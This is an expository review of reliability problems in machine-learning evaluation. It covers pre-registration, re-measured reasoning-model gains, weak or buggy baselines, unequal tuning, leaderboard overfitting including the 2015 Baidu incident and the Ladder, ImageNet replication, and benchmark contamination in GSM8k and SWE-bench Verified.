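Clinical trials have a clear deadline for registration, which is before the first patient receives treatment. Machine-learning research has no such clear deadline, because researchers mostly work with public datasets that they may have used for years, and they cannot prove that they have not already looked at the data. Søgaard and colleagues discuss this problem in a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports pre-registration in language research, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates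 studying soldiers to test two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. Hippocrates looks at the early results, sees that only the second hypothesis is holding up, and registers that one. His prediction is then certain to succeed, and the other hypothesis goes unreported.

Zeny replies that researchers could register before they collect the data. Socart answers that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and that few papers in the field introduce a new dataset. Zeny thinks more new test data would be good anyway. That is true, but for most current work registration still depends on trust.

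Researchers can also easily run an experiment before registering it if it takes only an afternoon. Zeny says that any system can be tricked, but that registration would still make research more open on average. The problem is less of a concern for experiments that take weeks on a large cluster, because researchers cannot casually run them twice and have more to gain from a reviewer who spots a design flaw beforehand.

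Socart's other main worry is that registration would discourage exploration. He cites a 2019 study of a language model trained on many languages, which found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even those with different scripts, and that this transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed all these findings in advance. Zeny answers that exploratory work would not need registering. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*. They surveyed 115 biostatistics articles, found that most such research is exploratory, and recommend written protocols especially for work that claims to confirm something.

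Socart still objects that if reviewers treat registration as a mark of quality, supervisors will steer their students away from exploring. He also argues that strictness about hypotheses can backfire. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect one technique to win, and it loses. Ann reports the actual winner and pretends she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until his favourite comes out ahead. Ann's paper is dishonest about what she predicted, but unlike Bob's, it correctly identifies the better technique. Zeny replies that Ann should be free to relabel her study as exploratory, which seems the best solution, provided that reviewers do not punish her for it.

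In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020), the psychologist who defends late hypotheses, considers registration unnecessary if researchers explain their reasoning, publish their data and code, and show that their conclusions survive other reasonable analyses. On this view, if a researcher planned to use test A but used test B, readers need to know whether B is a good test and can ignore the change of plan. This is persuasive for published studies, but failed studies often never become papers, and openness in published papers does not reveal them. Registered reports address that problem by promising publication in advance. Private, time-stamped plans and Rubin's alternative do not.

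The most practical objection is that researchers do not keep to their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team analyzed 385 pre-registered studies and registered reports that measured electrical activity in the brain. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of the 92 fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes that seem unimportant to them, and he does not suspect fraud.

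Machine-learning authors changed their plans too. In *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020) predicted that a program that chooses its own training images would do better with a carefully selected first batch than with a random one. They replaced three of the approved selection methods with two newer ones, ran each experiment three times instead of five, and tested seven of the ten planned ways of choosing later images. The results were inconclusive. The researchers listed all these changes in a separate section, so readers can discount the findings accordingly, and the plan is still more informative than having none.

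### After the workshops

The organisers held the 2021 workshop partly because researchers had asked for another, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*. They opened it with a summary of the positive and negative results so far, and invited authors from the 2020 workshop to discuss their experience. Yet in 2023 Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had changed practice, and cited a 2021 complaint that no AI venue supported pre-registration.

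The time and effort required are a likely reason. At the 2021 workshop, the deadline for results was more than seven months after the deadline for proposals, and the organisers had to arrange two rounds of review for each paper. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, concludes that such a registry would probably take more effort than it was worth, and proposes small grants for writing up negative results instead. NeurIPS has meanwhile given more attention to checking claims after publication, and in 2026 it made a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track, according to its announcement *MLRC 2026*.

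## Reported gains in language-model reasoning, measured again in 2025

Most machine-learning papers have no pre-registered plan, but other researchers can still check a claimed gain by measuring it again. Several groups did this in 2025 for language models that write out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of this kind, along with smaller models trained to imitate R1's solutions. Many groups then tried to improve on small models like these.

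Papers reporting these gains mostly used one of two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model trains on worked solutions, often written by a larger model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Many groups measured the result on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. It has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

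### Lucky runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems. The standard error of one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9.1 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points here. A group that runs the test ten times and reports the best score should therefore expect to report about 64%. It should expect the same if it tests ten changes that have no effect, once each, and reports the best score.

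The calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard for the model. Scores vary less between runs when the problems differ in difficulty, because the model nearly always solves the easy ones and nearly always fails the hard ones. If it has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and a 10% chance for each problem in the other half, its average is still 50%, but the standard error falls to 5.5 points and the best of ten runs is only about 8 points too high.

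Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores actually vary from run to run. DeepSeek's smallest imitation model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solves about 29% of the AIME 2024 problems. Its score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs, compared with 8.3 if all the problems had been equally hard. (The paper's text gives a range of 5 to 15 points for such small tests, but the AIME 2024 figures in its main tables are all below 9.) With a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the best of ten runs would still be, on average, nearly 10 points above the model's average score. Other groups had used reinforcement learning to build twelve models from this one, and ten of them gained less than that when they were re-measured.

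Averaging scores over repeated runs removes most of this luck. The standard deviation of the average falls to 1.9 points with ten runs and 1.0 with thirty. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least thirty runs on small benchmarks, though they used ten in their main comparison to save computing time.

### The same test for every model

The groups had tested their models with different software, prompts and settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested up to nine models, varying one condition at a time. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Leaving out the prompt format that a model had seen in training lowered its score, yet one model did better after a passage of meaningless filler Latin than after a prompt written for mathematics. On AIME 2024, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points across five computing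 clusters. Even with identical software and the same type of processor, one model scored 7.3% on the team's own machines and 11.3% on rented ones. If researchers test their new model themselves but copy the baseline's score from an older paper, any of these differences can be mistaken for progress.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested more than 50 models, using the same software and the same type of rented machine for all of them. Each model took the three smallest of six mathematics tests ten times and the others three times. They chose the best temperature for each model. They then compared each trained model, problem by problem, with the model it was trained from, and counted a gain as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time.

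The group could directly compare its own AIME 2024 scores with published ones for four of the models. Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 29.7%, DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 37.0%, FastCuRL from 43.1% to 36.3%, and II-Thought from 34.2% to 32.0%. The larger drops are more likely to come from differences in settings or hardware, or from the choice of which saved version of a model to report, than from lucky runs. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the original papers had averaged between 16 and 64 attempts at each problem, which should have brought the standard deviation below 2 points.

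The table gives the re-measured accuracy, in per cent, of six models before and after the training that their developers added.

| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5 billion parameters) | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion) | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Nemotron-RR (1.5 billion) | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 48.3 | 22.3 → 33.0 |
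| Oat-Zero (7 billion) | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| DAPO (32 billion) | Reinforcement learning | 8.0 → 43.0 | 2.3 → 32.3 |
| OpenThinker3 (7 billion) | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.3 → 66.7 | 7.3 → 57.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best overall, and its gains carried over to the newer AIME 2025 problems. Results for reinforcement learning were mixed. None of the three Open-RS models improved significantly on any of the six tests. Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the older test. On MATH500, a larger benchmark, its score rose from 64.3% to 79.4%, but Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the starting model scored 82.9%.

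The paper concludes that most reinforcement learning brought only modest improvements. This is fair for the early attempts to improve DeepSeek's small models, but not for Nemotron-RR, which gained significantly on all six tests, or DAPO, which gained 35 points on AIME 2024. A gain that misses the significance threshold may also be real. DeepScaleR's 8-point gain on AIME 2024 missed the threshold while an almost equal gain on AIME 2025 met it, and 30 problems are too few to settle whether such a gain is real.

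### Baselines that scored too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting score is too low. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, the last of whom also worked on the *Sober Look* paper, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Some of these had reported that a model improved even when the rewards were random or the training set contained a single problem. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the original model, before reinforcement learning, than the developer's own report or the *Sober Look* results did. In several cases, the model's score after reinforcement learning was lower than the original model's score in a proper test.

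One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a Qwen model gained 28.8 points on MATH500 from rewards for correct answers, 24.6 from rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 from random rewards. It put the untrained model's score at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From that higher starting point, the gain from random rewards would be only about 6 points. Chandak and colleagues suspect that much of the training taught the model to write answers in a form the scoring program could read, which a better prompt could have achieved without training.

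A reader objected to this comparison in the comments on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, which was also posted on the forum LessWrong. The better test might have added 15 points to every score, both before and after training, and the gain would then stand. Checking this would require running the same test on both versions of the model. The post's authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They added that two other papers had also measured about 64% for the untrained model. The reader rightly concluded that the seven papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims were false.

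The surprising results may hold for some models but not others. *Spurious Rewards* reported that its method often failed on models from other developers. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting findings to how well a model suits the task before reinforcement learning starts.

A series of papers had reported that mixing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning produced better reasoning models than the standard method of fine-tuning first and then applying reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found that many of these papers relied on a baseline weakened by software bugs. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into parts and adds up their gradients. Since September 2024, a bug in one popular package had caused it to use only the first part's gradient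 when running in a certain memory-saving mode. A second, less harmful bug gave some examples too much weight. Together, the bugs lowered a fine-tuned model's average score from 54.0 to 48.3. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the main bug affected only the baseline.

With both bugs fixed, the standard method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best of five mixed methods. On a model from another developer, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Limozin and colleagues took most of the competing scores from the original papers and re-ran only two of the methods, once each. One mixed method also kept a small lead on tests outside mathematics. Still, the claimed advantage in mathematics disappeared. Nobody appears to have intended this. Researchers can easily overlook a low baseline because it produces the result they hoped for.

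### A tuned method against an untuned one

For one of the five mixed methods, the baseline scored low because of poor settings, not a bug. Fine-tuning alone averaged 48.3 with the settings described in that method's paper, but 53.8 when Limozin and colleagues used the settings from two of the other papers. This cut the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

A training method has many settings, such as the learning rate. Researchers have long tended to spend weeks adjusting these for their own method while running the older one with default values, and then to credit the new idea with gains that came from the tuning. Repeating the test can expose a lucky run but not this mistake, because a well-tuned method does score higher every time.

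Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found it in one field after another:

- **Language models.** In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom carefully tuned the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s. On a standard benchmark it reached a perplexity of 58.3, where lower is better. A newer design of about the same size had reported 65.4.
- **Image generators.** Mario Lucic and colleagues gave seven versions of the generative adversarial network the same budget for tuning. They found no evidence that any of them consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper.
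- **Recommender systems.** Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach tried in 2019 to reproduce 18 neural methods from leading conferences and managed it for seven. Simple older methods often beat six of the seven.
- **Metric learning**, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In 2020 Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim compared the methods on equal terms and found that the improvements were marginal at best.

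### Optimisers under equal tuning

In 2025 the same question came up for *optimisers*, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a network's weights. Most developers of language models use AdamW for pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Papers on newer optimisers had typically claimed that they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

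They tuned every optimiser the same way. They started from settings close to those in the paper that introduced it, then tried a range of values for one setting while holding the rest fixed. They kept the best value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, moved on to the next setting, and repeated this until nothing helped. To measure an optimiser's speed-up, they calculated how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion words and the other optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

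The AdamW baseline in many earlier papers used a learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speed-up as large as those reported for many of the new optimisers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Wen and colleagues point out that the developers of Soap, who were among the few to tune their baseline separately, had claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, the claim closest to Wen and colleagues' own measurements.

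Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion works best with a *weight decay* (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. The optimisers' ranking also changed during training, so a group that stopped early could misjudge which was best.

Unequal tuning can hurt the new method too. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the new optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrinks in larger models mainly because researchers set the new optimisers up badly. Fully tuning a large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for how each optimiser's settings should change with model size. With these rules, three of the new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast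 as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules weren't used.

This is a plausible objection to the figure of 1.1. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings for the largest model and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. The two studies used different setups, so they do not settle how the speed-up changes with size, but both measured a speed-up well below 2. A speed-up of 1.4 would still be a large saving, because pretraining accounts for most of the cost of a language model.

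### Telling real gains from false ones

Some gains are too large for any of these explanations. OpenThinker3 gained 54 points on AIME 2024 and 50 on AIME 2025, averaged over ten runs and under the same test conditions as the model it started from. For smaller gains, the first precaution is to repeat the training as well as the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each finished model many times, but this does not show how much the score depends on the random seed used in training.

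The number of training runs needed for each method follows from a standard formula:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs and d is the gain to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes about 99, which is more than almost anyone can run.

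The spread is sometimes smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three training runs for each of several ways of teaching models to write code. The standard deviation across runs was at most about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. The methods ranked in the same order with every seed. With a spread of half a point, roughly four runs per method would be enough to detect a one-point gain. But researchers cannot know the spread without repeating the training at least a few times. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one model with three seeds and found that the differences between runs invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

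Confidence intervals show how much of a result could be due to chance. *LEAD* (2026), which presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning, reports results from three training runs and a confidence interval for how the gain might change with a different selection of questions. The intervals exclude zero for the smaller model, but the paper reports that the interval for the larger one includes zero.

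Repeated runs and intervals do not correct for a poorly tuned baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to tune the baseline with at least as much care and computing power as their own method, and to state the budget, for example "30 validation runs" for every algorithm. Reporting the budget takes little effort and lets readers judge the comparison.

### How many papers report repeated runs

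*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) provides the best recent count, though it covers only comparisons in which one language model grades the answers of others. It audited 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Human coders found that 17% stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, and automated coders found 20%. Between 46% and 67% reported any kind of uncertainty, depending on how the coders counted it. The median of 60 claimed improvements that Anand collected was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, while the smallest difference the benchmarks could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. These thresholds may be somewhat high, because Anand's panel of grading models included a deliberately weak one.

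*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a smaller audit, scores well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations, to see whether others could repeat them. The four papers on older kinds of test averaged 0.66. The eight on tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, averaged 0.38, and none of them fully specified the software environment in which the models ran.

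## New test sets for ImageNet and what repeated testing does to scores

### The Baidu incident

A score can also be too high because researchers have used the same test too often. This caused a public scandal in 2015 at a competition based on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The organisers kept the test images' labels secret, so teams had to upload their programs' answers to a server to get a score. The rules allowed each team two uploads a week.

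Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a team from the Chinese company Baidu submitted at least 200 times from at least 30 accounts, according to the organisers' statement on ImageNet (2015). The rule allowed fewer than 50 submissions over that time. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period in March. The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, contacted the team three days later and announced the incident on 19 May.

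The team had reported a record error rate of 4.58%. Google had reached 4.8%, using batch normalisation, and Microsoft 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). The organisers explained that extra submissions help in two ways. A team can test many similar programs and report the one that scored best by luck. It can also use the test results to decide what to work on next, which should depend only on the training and validation data.

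The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked Baidu not to submit any for 12 months. Ren Wu, the team's leader, apologised for what he called a mistake. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu then held its own inquiry and dismissed him. Wu denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless".

Luck alone probably did not produce Baidu's lead of 0.22 percentage points over Google. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate of about 4.6% has a standard error of 0.07 points. The best of 200 unrelated and equally good programs would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's entries were also variations on similar designs that probably made many of the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck. Using the scores to guide later choices can inflate them much more than picking the best of many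 unrelated programs does.

### Adaptive overfitting

*Adaptive overfitting* occurs when scores rise on one test set, but not on new data, because earlier test results guided later choices. As an extreme example, suppose a competition has 10,000 yes/no questions, and the organisers chose the correct answers by tossing a coin, so nobody can expect to score above 50% on new questions.

An entrant submits 400 lists of random answers. By luck, about half of them score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The entrant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so a list that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%. Every list now scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. The entrant then makes a final list using the most common answer to each question across the 400 lists.

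On any one question, an average of 201.6 of the 400 lists are now right, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that the majority is right is therefore about Φ(1.6/10), or 56%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final list scores about 56% on the leaderboard, although the entrant never read a question. On new questions, the same voting would be right 50% of the time.

The result is very different if the entrant fixes all the lists in advance and does nothing with the scores except pick the highest. For k fixed lists and n questions, a standard bound applies:

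P(any score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 400 lists and 10,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 2.2 points of the truth. With 10,000 lists, this margin rises only to 2.5 points, but the majority vote would score about 79%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack in which the entrant discards the bad lists instead of reversing them. Honest researchers do something similar, though not with random answers, if they keep every change that raises the test score and drop every change that lowers it.

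### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, guards against this by splitting its test data. During the competition, entrants see their scores on one part, the public leaderboard. The other part decides the winner. This protects the prize but not the public leaderboard. Kaggle also limits how often entrants may submit and rounds scores to five decimal places, but that rounding is much too fine to stop the attack. With 10,000 questions, even rounding to about one percentage point would not stop it.

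Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a scoring method that reveals less by reporting a new score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is one point and the best score so far is 70%. Entries that score 65% and 70.4% both get the reply "70%", while an entry that scores 71.3% gets "71%", rounded to the nearest point. In the coin-tossing example, almost every random list would get the same reply, so the entrant could not tell which lists to reverse.

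The method works because an entrant can improve by a full margin only a limited number of times. With a one-point margin, that is at most about a hundred times between 0% and 100%, however many entries they submit. Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions on a test set of n examples, the leaderboard's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, the error can be proportional to √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

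They also designed a version that calculates the margin from the data, by taking the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new entry and the previous best and dividing it by √n. When they tried it on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. A few entries in the top ten swapped places, but the differences between them weren't statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so this result shows only that the Ladder did no harm. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and from a simulated attack, in which ordinary scores quickly became far too high and the Ladder's did not.

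The Ladder is weaker against an entrant with many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Against a team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's, the organisers would need 30 times as much. For this case, Blum and Hardt suggested a stricter variant that compares each entry with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

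### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years, many of them by adjusting settings directly on the test images. If adaptive overfitting was as serious as the theory allows, much of the reported progress in that time could have been false.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making new test sets the same way as the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they returned to the larger collection the original images came from and matched the keywords within each class. Two graduate students followed the original labelling instructions and produced a set of 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the same period as the originals. Paid online workers viewed grids of 48 pictures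 and selected those that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture. The final set had 10,000 images, ten for each class.

They then tested models from a decade of research. Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
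|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The ranking of the models is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop. The newest models came after the most years of tuning on the old test images. If that tuning had produced false gains, these models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, shrinking their lead over older ones. Instead, the order hardly changed, and the better models generally lost less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead grew to about 11 points. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69.

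Recht and colleagues admitted that this does not rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. If tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same too. But a uniform increase would not affect the field's conclusions about which methods were better.

### The dispute over the drop

Recht and colleagues thought that the new images were slightly harder. To check, they built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. They measured how easy each image was to recognise by the share of workers who had selected it. In the main version, they matched this share to that of the original images, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they took only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, accuracy fell by 3.2 points. When they took the most frequently selected images, it rose by 2.1 points. Accuracy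 therefore varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled images they chose.

This was puzzling because the main version should have been as easy as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. The paper illustrates it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and tries to match the piles by keeping only the fair coins that landed heads every time. The selected coins look identical to the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would show it.

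Ten workers per image gave similarly noisy measurements. Most photographs from Flickr were less clear than the ones in ImageNet, so a new image with a high share was more likely to have got it by chance. Recht and colleagues had measured average shares of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per image and got 85% for the old images and 81% for the new ones, so the new images were in fact harder.

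After correcting for this, they estimated that the real drop was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, instead of 11.7. They could not determine how much of that came from adaptive overfitting and how much from other differences between the test sets. The correction also reduced the multiplier from about 1.1 to 1.01. The lead of better models therefore no longer clearly grew on new images, but it did not shrink either, so the main argument against adaptive overfitting still holds.

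### The Kaggle competitions

A rebuilt test set always differs somewhat from the original. Kaggle's competitions avoid this problem because the company usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been lower than their public ones.

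Only five of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy had large average gaps between public and private scores. One of the five had not split its data randomly, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and the last had recordings from only seven people. Among the top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically about a point or less. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and doubt that limits on reusing test sets make research more reliable.

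The evidence for that last point is weaker. Statistical tests found more small gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top entries. Kaggle also limits submissions, and its entrants know that the private score decides who wins, so they have a good reason not to chase the public one. The ImageNet result is more reassuring because researchers who publish on an ordinary benchmark have no private score to worry about, and so had every reason to chase the public one.

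### Hardt's account of why benchmarks work

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, has offered several reasons why repeated testing did so little harm. One is that researchers who pay attention to a new result only when it clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. This explanation depends on researchers ignoring small gains, which they do not always do, as the claims about language-model reasoning on 30 problems showed.

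Competing models are often similar, which also helps because it reduces the role of luck in selecting among them. Suppose two models are equally good and give different answers on only 200 of 10,000 images, with one of them right each time. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √200 images, or 0.14 percentage points. If their mistakes were unrelated and each was right 75% of the time, the standard deviation would be 0.61 points. Engstrom and colleagues note that a 2019 study by Hardt and others found evidence that this similarity reduces adaptive overfitting.

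In his book on benchmarks, Hardt also trusts rankings more than the scores themselves. The ImageNet study supports him. The reported 83% was a poor estimate of the best model's accuracy on photographs in general, but the rankings were a good guide to which model to use.

Hardt now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about the book. His earlier reassurance came from a time when researchers comparing image classifiers usually trained them on the same images and kept the test images out of training. Language model developers instead choose their own training data, mostly from the web, where many benchmarks are also available.

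### Contamination and a new school-maths test

*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can do more harm than repeated testing. This is because the model can memorise the answers, whereas a researcher who reuses a test set learns only one score per attempt. Developers try to remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss reworded questions.

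Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI adapted the ImageNet experiment to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They rebuilt GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems from 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from any language model. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also matched the new problems to GSM8k in number of steps and size of answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained, and these became the new test, GSM1k.

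The new problems were about as hard as the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both.

On the new problems, the accuracy of some newer models fell by as much as 8%, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions, a sign of memorisation, tended to have larger drops. The relationship was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap.

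The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had memorised some. They pointed out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and that Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the affected models did more than recall memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

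### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was a more serious problem in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. In each task, a model gets a bug report from a public software project and must fix the code. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then routinely used SWE-bench Verified to advertise new models.

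In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The company had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

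- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various other faults.

The engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If a model could pass them only by knowing the original solution, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

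OpenAI also found direct evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly recalled the software version that had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or solutions. Gemini recited one task's description and fix when given little more than the task's ID.

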